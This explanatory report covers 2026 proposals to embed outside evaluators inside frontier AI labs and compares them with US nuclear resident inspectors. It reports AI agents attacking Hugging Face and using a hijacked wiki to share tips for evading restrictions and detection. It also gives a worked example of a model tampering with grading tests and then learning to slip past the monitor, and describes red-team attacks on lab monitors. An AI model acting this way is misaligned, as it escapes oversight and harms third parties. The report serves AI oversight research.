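# Embedded oversight inside frontier AI labs: proposals, precedents and the coordination problem

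## What embedded oversight is and why it was proposed

Embedded oversight is an arrangement in which people from outside an AI company work inside it for a period, with access close to an employee's, and watch how it trains, tests and uses its models. The idea became a public commitment in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, promised it for his own company and called on governments to require it of other AI companies. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the same promise that day. By the end of November, one outside team was working inside Anthropic and four organisations had signed agreements with OpenAI. The terms of these agreements differed so much that "embedded" was already an imprecise term.

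Both companies are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The case for putting outsiders inside such labs starts from the fact that most of what they do with a model happens before the public hears of it.

### The stages that outsiders miss

A frontier lab starts by training a very large neural network to predict text. It then trains the network further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers see when a behaviour first appeared. Well before any release, staff may already be using the new model inside the company to write software and run experiments, which is called internal deployment. Meanwhile, safety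 staff test the model for dangerous abilities and for alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers and users intend. Managers then consider the findings and decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards.

The public sees the model after that decision, along with whatever documents the lab chooses to publish. The main one is the risk report, the lab's own account of the dangers its models pose and of its safeguards. A few third-party evaluators (organisations outside the lab that test its models or review its safety practices) get access somewhat earlier. The nonprofit METR, for instance, published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September.

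Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who drew up a taxonomy of the kinds of access a lab can grant, observed that outside evaluators often get limited use of the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. They also noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

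More time with the finished model would help, but it would not show what happened in earlier stages such as training. If a model does well on a test of honesty, it may be honest, or reinforcement learning may have taught it to pass tests of that kind, and its score would be the same either way. Cotra (2026) raised this difficulty about the alignment benchmarks that labs report in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Someone who can examine the training tasks, the grader's scores and the checkpoints has at least some evidence for telling the two explanations apart.

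Pre-release testing can come too late to catch harm from internal deployment. In a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. A model that has spent weeks writing code on a lab's own computers could already have done harm there before a pre-release tester examines it. Testing a model also cannot show whether managers followed the company's written policy when deciding whether to release it, or which objections they overrode.

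Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models work covertly against their developers, went into OpenAI in November to investigate four questions. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists them as whether training gives a model an incentive to subvert the controls on it, whether evaluations can provoke such subversion, whether it occurs during internal deployment, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An outsider with a finished model can attempt the second question. The first requires training records, the third requires logs of what the model did inside the company, and the fourth requires the model's raw reasoning and the lab's tools for monitoring it.

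### How embedded evaluators differ from other overseers

An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the lab for a period, with access to people, systems and records. Outsiders have long scrutinized companies, and several familiar kinds of overseer look similar but differ in how long they stay, what they see and whom they answer to.

| Overseer | How long they stay | What they see | Whom they answer to |
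|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tester | Briefly, shortly before a launch | A nearly finished model and selected documents | Their own organisation, within the lab's terms |
| Yearly auditor | A few weeks each year | Accounts and records, largely by sample | The company's shareholders |
| Court-appointed monitor | A fixed term, often of years | Whatever bears on the court's order | The court |
| Resident inspector | Permanently at one site | The plant, its records and its staff | A government regulator |
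| Embedded evaluator, as Amodei proposed it | Continuously | Roughly what the lab's own risk staff see | Their own organisation and, through what they publish, the public |

The resident inspector in the table is a government inspector stationed permanently at one site, as at US nuclear plants. An embedded evaluator would have a similarly long stay but see much of what a colleague sees. The Indian Express reported that under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have desks in Anthropic's offices, access badges, company laptops, and permissions mostly comparable to those of the internal risk assessment teams. "Employee-like access" is shorthand for access to tools, documents and colleagues that is roughly equal to that of the lab's own risk staff, with named exceptions.

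Evaluators had already tried limited forms of embedded oversight. In a project METR published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents (models that take actions on computers by themselves) and found several new vulnerabilities. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

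Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 allows a closer comparison, because METR reviewed two parts of it on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not ask for any confidential passages to be removed. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) sixteen days later, and for this review Anthropic had supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. One partial disagreement does not establish that the extra access produced it, but a reviewer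 with only the company's text would struggle to support such a disagreement.

The last column of the table shows where the arrangement is weakest. The monitor has the backing of a court, and the resident inspector has the backing of a regulator. The evaluators of 2026 relied on an agreement with the company they were examining, and their main leverage was the right to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to publish without the company's editorial control. Amodei's precedent was banking, where supervisors from the regulator sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* noted that Anthropic repeated the comparison in October and admitted it was imperfect. One imperfection is that the regulator sends the bank examiner,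 whereas Anthropic chose METR.

A long stay also risks capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees. Evaluators who share an office with a lab's staff for a year may start to see problems the way the staff do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) made independence a condition of the work, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the lab or depend on it financially or operationally.

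An outsider who works inside a lab mainly to counsel it, rather than to verify its claims for others, is an embedded adviser, not an evaluator in this sense. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models and is one of the four organisations OpenAI signed with, is close to the line between the two. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi wrote that this looked a lot like contract work.

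### The reasons given in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for embedding evaluators in AI labs as part of a proposal for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. A promise to pace is hard to check from outside a lab. A lab could announce a longer period of testing but keep training at full speed, and a competitor that kept its word would lose ground to it. Evaluators who can see the training runs would notice, so Amodei called embedding the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

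Two developments had persuaded him that the pace was too high. Since roughly the summer of 2026, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, happens in internal deployment, where a lab's models do research for the lab and customers see only the lab's products.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined from inside the company how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how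 to interpret it. Access let outsiders study a question they could not otherwise have examined properly, but it did not settle the question.

Amodei's second development was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went after targets nobody had asked them to touch. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incidents themselves are harder to discount than his forecast. Amodei wrote that similar though less severe ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four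 firms*.

All of this can happen without a product on the market. When an agent misbehaves during training or testing, the evidence is in the lab's own logs, and outsiders learn of it if a victim notices or the lab discloses it. Labs do not always disclose such incidents. Before the Hugging Face attack, according to Nolan, OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection. OpenAI kept quiet about it until researchers found out.

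Another reason for embedding evaluators is that a company writes its own risk report and has both good and bad motives for leaving things out. Anthropic said that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer was to show the material to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Amodei, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express, wrote that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow.

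This last reason seems the strongest of the three for embedding in particular. It holds even if Amodei's timetable is far too pessimistic and there is no need to slow down, because readers of a risk report cannot know what was left out.

Cotra shared the worry about losing control of AI but had a serious doubt about the whole approach. She thought verifying and auditing were valuable roles for outside groups, but feared that the discussion had turned to them too early. An auditor needs a definite claim to check and an accepted method for checking it. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, she argued, and companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could confirm or refute. Nor is there a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. She wanted the evidence itself to be public, because a field that relies on opaque judgement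 cannot develop standards. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to the situation she feared, because most of its best evidence was withheld and the public could not retrace much of the reasoning behind a credible organisation's judgement.

### From September to December 2026

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, just after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Several colleagues had backed Coxon. The essay proposed three steps, the first of which is for each frontier lab to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the lab follows safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally. The second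 and third steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide, depend on other companies and governments.

Altman replied the same day. He agreed with Amodei on the need to pace the frontier and said it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Critics used that phrase against the company two months later.

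On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the industry signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside check, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. For the outside check, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended," as worded in The Western Journal's *White House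 Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

A company can comply with that clause by doing much less than Amodei's first step involves. The clause does not require the evaluator to work inside the company, stay for a minimum period or publish anything. The signatories also did not create a common government-appointed auditor or agree on a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out.

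Anthropic announced on 15 October that its first team had started. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

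OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research would send six people for four months. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days earlier, had said that the lab's access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord but, as thezvi observed, did not mention Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the programme fell far short of that pledge. OpenAI answered that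 no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Also in November, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary commitments to law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined frontier AI legislation based on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still regarded a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Transluce's staff were due to begin their six weeks at OpenAI in early December, and a second, broader assessment was intended for early 2027.

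## Settling what the embedded team is for

METR's team at Anthropic took on something close to all three jobs in Amodei's essay (verifying commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment). According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the team will assess the company's models, safety practices and approach to risk management. OpenAI's agreements are narrower, and thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

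A lab could also ask outsiders for advice on making its models safer, or for permission to go ahead with a training run or a release. Each of these five jobs needs different access and a different relationship with the lab's staff, and some conflict when the same people do them.

### What each job requires

A verifier needs a claim that could turn out to be false. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, the company monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. An evaluator could test that claim by comparing the deployments in the computing records with those the monitors cover, and asking engineers about any gaps. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims about scheming (a model covertly subverting its developers in pursuit of goals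 they did not intend).

A verifier can check only the claims a lab makes, so if a lab keeps perfectly to a weak safety policy, the verifier would have to report that it did. The lab may also choose the evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, it had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. METR also wanted outsiders to make their own assessments, which might start from different ideas of what could go wrong.

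Assessing alignment is mostly work of the second, more open-ended sort. The evaluators are looking for misbehaviour that nobody has described yet, so they need checkpoints, training records and the freedom to change their priorities as they learn, rather than a fixed checklist. METR proposed an alignment assessment that would survey misalignment broadly. OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote that thezvi quoted, that the scope it had agreed with METR was less expansive, though METR sets its own priorities within the one training run that the agreement covers.

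No team doing this work can honestly certify a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's tests as proxies, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and not always better. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases.

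A researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, described two ways to show that an alignment assessment is reliable. One is to check whether the model can fool the tests. The other is to plant misbehaviour in a similar model and see whether the tests catch it. The researcher argued that current evidence does not strongly support either kind of claim. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise judged the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. An embedded team can report what it found and how hard it looked, which is useful but much less than many readers will want.

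In July 2026, about a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents after they happen. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, deep investigations of the worst ones. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

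Investigators would first establish what the agent did, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies of the model, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also assess whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

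The Decoder explained that to answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. A more thorough investigation could include ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested starting with narrower ones to give the public the basic facts sooner.

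The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A commenter on the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, praised their work but blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms, and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Whether or not that is the right standard, an investigator can't accept a fixed list of questions from the lab, because the list may not cover the cause.

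Advisers depend mainly on trust. They are most useful when staff show them half-finished ideas and admit doubts, and staff will do less of that if any conversation might end up in a public report. So a lab that wants candid advice has to promise some confidentiality, which makes the adviser a poor source of information for anyone else.

Approving or stopping work takes authority that the lab must obey, a standard for using it, and someone who can decide quickly. At OpenAI this authority is internal. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An outsider with a veto would have to join that process or override it. They would also lose some detachment, because anyone who approves a training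 run has a reason to defend that decision if the run goes wrong.

### Why advising and verifying conflict

If an outsider helps a lab design the system that monitors its AI agents and has to judge six months later whether the system works, the obvious problem is that the outsider would be embarrassed to report a failure. A sufficiently honest person might overcome this.

The outsider designed the monitor to catch the attacks they could think of. Even if they are honest, they will probably overlook the same attacks when testing it, and the monitor will pass. A tester who did not design the monitor will have blind spots too, but is less likely to have the same ones.

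One could object that any useful verifier gives advice. METR's first test of Anthropic's monitors exposed weaknesses that the company would want to fix. METR's *Updates* describe a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities. It would make no sense to withhold such findings until a report was ready. Charnock and colleagues say that one of the main benefits of embedding is finding and fixing weaknesses before they cause an incident, and they want evaluators to publish recommendations that the lab has not yet addressed.

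This objection is right, though evaluators can still describe a failure without designing the remedy. They can report that a lab's monitor missed 12 of their 40 attacks and share the transcripts, but whoever proposes replacing the monitor with a particular classifier should not later test that classifier. This matters in practice because Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to check whether corrective measures remain effective, and evaluators who designed those measures would be checking their own work.

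This rule has a drawback, because few people understand how to monitor a capable AI system, and a lab that has some of them in the building will want their help with the repair. In the first months of an arrangement, or after a serious incident, their help may well be worth the loss of independence. The team could then name the safeguards its members helped to design and leave those for another organisation to test.

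### What earlier proposals asked for

Early outside tests of frontier models did not really amount to any of these jobs. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release, but in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it asked readers not to treat either model as audited. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Nobody had formally committed to using the results in deployment decisions, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

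In a later online discussion, a METR staff member suggested forms of scrutiny that would take less of METR's time than full evaluations. One was to embed a METR employee in a lab to observe its processes. This was an early version of the verifier's job, because the observer could see whether the lab followed its own procedures and wouldn't have to test a model. The staff member also said that the labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise.

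Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued for employee-level access in 2024, but for research. He was a contractor at Anthropic so that he could use its models to study how scheming might arise. He said that outside researchers with such access could do work that needs a lab's models while staying freer of its influence than employees, and that some might become third-party evaluators. Critics answered that most of the conflict of interest would remain, since a researcher who hopes for access again may hold back criticism. Greenblatt agreed that relying on a lab for access was a drawback, but he still thought that having no job or shares at the lab made a substantial difference.

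His contract shows that the arrangement was far from oversight. He could use the company's confidential information only for the company's benefit and to do the work it had engaged him for, and he needed written permission to disclose any of it. Those terms may suit a research collaboration, but a verifier who reports to the public could not work under them.

Legal scholars began with government supervision. Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, examined an approach in which the state gives regulatory staff the power to gather information and wide discretion in how they act on it, as in bank supervision. A supervisor can ask about whatever looks worrying that month without waiting for the company to make a claim, which suits a technology that changes faster than rules do. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills suggested that supervision might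 be the best way to avoid both stifling innovation and failing to reduce the risks. He also acknowledged that supervisors wield real power, sometimes with little accountability. A later post, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, built on his work and argued that finance is a more instructive precedent than nuclear power.

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors published the auditing proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, in January 2026. It was the founding framework of his new institute AVERI, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels, and the deeper the examination, the more confidence an auditor may express. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one AI system, querying several versions of the model and reading a limited amount of non-public information.

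The second level takes months at least and also covers the company's practices. Auditors get partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of how managers reached decisions, and interviews with staff. They also see how the company allocates its computing power, which someone would need to know to check a promise to slow down. This is a verifier's job. The levels help readers judge how far to rely on an audit.

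By September 2026, Charnock and colleagues recommended more specifically that an embedded team cover at least how the lab monitors its internal AI agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. They chose these partly because outsiders could make progress on them soon. Amodei cared most about using the team to check that a lab keeps to a pacing commitment, which Charnock and colleagues listed as a possible extension. That ordering is sensible because the labs already had monitors and permissions to inspect, while their pacing commitments were still prospective.

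### One training result in three pairs of hands

Suppose a lab is training a model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and an automatic monitor flags attempts in which the model tampers with the tests that grade its code. The flags rise from 2 to 30 per thousand attempts between two checkpoints, and the model's score rises too. In practice, OpenAI tracks misalignment flags across training steps and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify a run.

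An embedded adviser works with the engineers to find the loophole in the grader, and suggests closing it and penalising flagged attempts. The flags fall to 3 per thousand and training continues. This repair is quick and may be exactly right. It may also have taught the model to tamper in ways the monitor does not recognise, which would reduce the flags too. The adviser can raise that possibility but has a stake in the repair having worked, and nobody outside the lab hears about the episode.

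A verifier starts with what the lab has promised. If the lab's policy requires a review after any sharp rise in flags, the verifier finds out when the alert arrived, who read it and what they decided. The verifier then checks the repair by reading a thousand unflagged attempts from before it and a thousand from after. Suppose the earlier batch contains almost no tampering and the later batch contains 25 cases. The true rate of tampering has then gone from about 30 per thousand to about 28, and the repair has mostly taught the model to evade the monitor. The verifier can tell the lab at once and the public later, but the reading takes time, and the run continues meanwhile unless the lab chooses to stop it.

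An inspector with the power to halt the run can do so on the day the flags rise, before anyone knows why. That is valuable if the model could already do damage, but it wastes money if the monitor was only misfiring on a new batch of tasks. To avoid a dispute each time, the inspector and the lab would need to agree beforehand on a trigger (such as a tenfold rise in flags), a deadline for the decision and an appeals process. The inspector would still need the verifier's sampling before letting the run resume. Engineers who know that one ambiguous chart can idle an entire computing cluster have a reason not to mention it, so the inspector would need to receive the monitor's output directly.

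## Organising the daily work, as nuclear plant inspectors do

A frontier lab produces far more records than six evaluators can read, so the team has to decide what to look at each day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors, has faced the same problem since the 1970s, and its resident inspectors follow a written routine.

### The resident inspector programme

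Federal inspectors used to travel to the plants from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing and evaluating inspections, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In June 1974 the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a trial in which some inspectors worked at or near the plants. The NRC considered leaving inspectors in the regional offices or basing them near clusters of plants, but in 1977 it decided to place resident inspectors at the plants.

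Twenty inspectors moved to plants in 1978. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. At the end of September 1979, the NRC had 40 residents instead of the planned 49, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident.

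Each plant now has at least two residents, and the NRC employed about 150 in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They have access equivalent to that of plant employees, and in the founding papers the NRC agreed that they could escort other NRC staff around the site. A resident can stay at one plant for up to seven years. The limit used to be five. The NRC (1997) thought the shorter limit had helped residents stay objective, but it also wanted to keep people who had learned a plant well. At fuel factories, the NRC (2026) requires residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and new residents typically overlap with their predecessors for about three months.

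Residents are generalists. Specialists in engineering, radiation protection and security visit from the regional offices to carry out their own inspections, and residents can refer problems to them.

### An inspector's working day

The routine comes from *Plant Status* (2026), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual. The NRC expects the routine to take about 804 hours a year at a site with two reactors, or a little under eight hours a week for each of two resident inspectors. They spend much of their remaining time on formal inspections.

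In the control room, a resident looks for alarms and for readings that do not fit the reactor's current state, and talks to the operators when they have time. Several times a week, the resident reads the operators' logs and standing orders and compares them with what the instruments show. If a reading is drifting, the resident finds out whether the operators have noticed, which tests the staff's alertness as well as the equipment.

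The resident then attends one of the plant's meetings, such as the daily planning meeting or the handover between shifts, to learn what work is coming up, which helps in choosing what to inspect. Each plant has a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how combinations of failures could damage the reactor core and how likely each one is. Priorities change with the state of the plant. For example, a backup pump matters much more when the main pump has been taken apart. Tours of the plant concentrate on the equipment that matters most to risk, but residents also visit areas that other inspections have missed and rooms that open only when the reactor is shut down.

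Staff at every plant keep a log of faults and how they fixed them. Residents screen every new entry and choose some for follow-up, watching especially for equipment that keeps failing. They also compare the log with problems they have found themselves. If an inspector saw a leak on Monday and nobody had logged it by Wednesday, staff may be ignoring problems they should report.

Inspectors cannot rely on the log alone, as an inspection of the Palisades plant in Michigan showed. Sensors there detected elevated airborne radiation on two days in February 2026. On several occasions when conditions called for staff to stop work, they did not write the required reports, according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026). An inspector who read only the reports would have missed those occasions.

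When an issue will take more than about half an hour to look into, the resident switches to a formal inspection procedure. Routine checks need not appear in an inspection report, so this rule means that anything substantial is examined by an established method and usually recorded. It also keeps the resident from spending the whole morning on one odd reading.

The inspector next decides whether a problem is more than minor. If it is, the NRC grades its importance to safety. Green means very low significance, and white is the next grade up. Problems graded as serious lead to extra inspections. Residents promptly tell the plant about significant problems and report them to NRC managers, who consider enforcement. The inspection report becomes public. In one report, the NRC gave the operator 30 days to dispute certain findings. At Palisades, the NRC judged that both violations it found had very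 low safety significance and imposed no penalty.

### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a large cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the steel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that only a stainless steel lining 6.35 mm thick remained where there should have been 165 mm of carbon steel. That lining was holding back the full pressure of the coolant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the incident the most serious safety issue for commercial nuclear power in the United States since Three Mile Island.

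At least one of the NRC's resident inspectors at the plant had seen part of the evidence. The same GAO report contains a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel lid, as shown to a resident inspector during the 2000 refuelling shutdown. An NRC team that investigated after the discovery found signs of the corrosion dating back to at least 1998. The team put much of the blame on the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, for not properly removing the deposits or recognising the corrosion, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

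The deposits may have caused so little alarm partly because of a judgement made years earlier. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry and the NRC concluded in 1993 that leaking tubes were unlikely to cause extensive corrosion of a vessel lid, because someone would detect the leaks first. An inspector who accepted that conclusion could easily mistake boric acid on the lid for a mere cleaning problem.

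The NRC's own task force found a wider failure. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of its work, the NRC had not integrated known or available information into its assessments of the plant's safety. Similar damage had occurred twice in 1987, and cracks in tubes of this kind were common. The resident who saw the rust needed to connect it to this history, or report it to someone who could.

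The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, investigated twice. His December 2002 report examined a later decision by NRC staff to let the plant delay an inspection of the tubes by about six weeks. According to ENR, he concluded that the staff did so largely out of concern about the cost to FirstEnergy. The commissioners rejected most of his findings. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, called one of the five partly correct and the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading."

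The NRC conceded much more on the other inquiry, which covered the 2000 shutdown. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, noted that the NRC had written a memorandum acknowledging an "institutional failure" in its work at the plant during that shutdown.

The failure at Davis-Besse was therefore mostly in interpreting the evidence and following it up. An inspector had received the evidence through being at the plant every day, and more visits to the control room would probably not have helped. The NRC later drew on the task force's lessons in its instructions for the daily review of the problem log, where it now tells residents to watch for worsening trends and repeated failures. In 2010, plant staff found another problem with Davis-Besse's vessel lid, this time during an inspection that the NRC had required.

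### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

Congress directed the NRC in 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and President Trump ordered it in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. In July 2025 the NRC began requiring only the minimum number of samples in each inspection procedure, instead of the average number it had previously expected. Michael King, the NRC's top staff official, proposed larger changes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). They would cut routine inspection at a representative site by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year.

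King kept at least two residents at every large operating plant. Because their own inspections would shrink too, he expected them to help with work that regional specialists had been doing, such as engineering inspections. He also recommended spending fewer hours on reviews of boric acid corrosion, which had damaged Davis-Besse.

He also wanted to change the grading. A problem would generally count as more than minor only if it had some actual impact, for example on the plant's stability or safety equipment. Plants would still have to fix minor problems, but the public would read about fewer of them.

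The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026 with several changes, listed in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). King had proposed ending the regular team inspection of how plants find and fix problems. The commissioners kept it, but only every three years and with two fewer inspectors. King had also proposed cutting engineering inspections from 280 hours a year to 175. The commissioners chose a 175-hour inspection every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year. In April the NRC voted to roughly halve the resources for security inspections.

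The case for the cuts rests on the industry's record. Since 2000, the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60%. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns had occurred at about half the rate of 2000 to 2004. The shutdown figures are persuasive because these events get counted however hard inspectors look. King also argued that some inspections found little. Over ten years, inspectors had made 972 findings under the procedure for reviewing plants' problem logs. Only 12 were white, and none of those came from the large team inspection.

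King's paper also warned that inspectors might miss hidden faults without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, and might take longer to notice early signs of declining safety. The NRC's Midwestern office, whose region includes Davis-Besse, did not concur, and its objection concerned the new grading rules. The NRC kept the details confidential.

In Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane worried about self-policing and pointed to Japan's Fukushima disaster, where the operator's own inspections had overlooked safety problems. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought inspectors could overlook things. Former commissioner Stephen Burns did not object to a reduction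 in itself but wanted the NRC to evaluate it carefully. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the NRC was losing its most experienced people and would replace them with interns and fellows, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

The improved record justifies some reduction, but it is weaker evidence about rare faults that develop slowly. The corrosion at Davis-Besse grew for years, and such a fault does not appear in the yearly figures until someone recognises it. Recognising it takes specialist knowledge, and the new programme reduces specialist inspections while keeping the resident inspectors. The NRC plans to assess the effects by December 2028. It will then also review its agreement with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself.

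### What an AI evaluation team could copy

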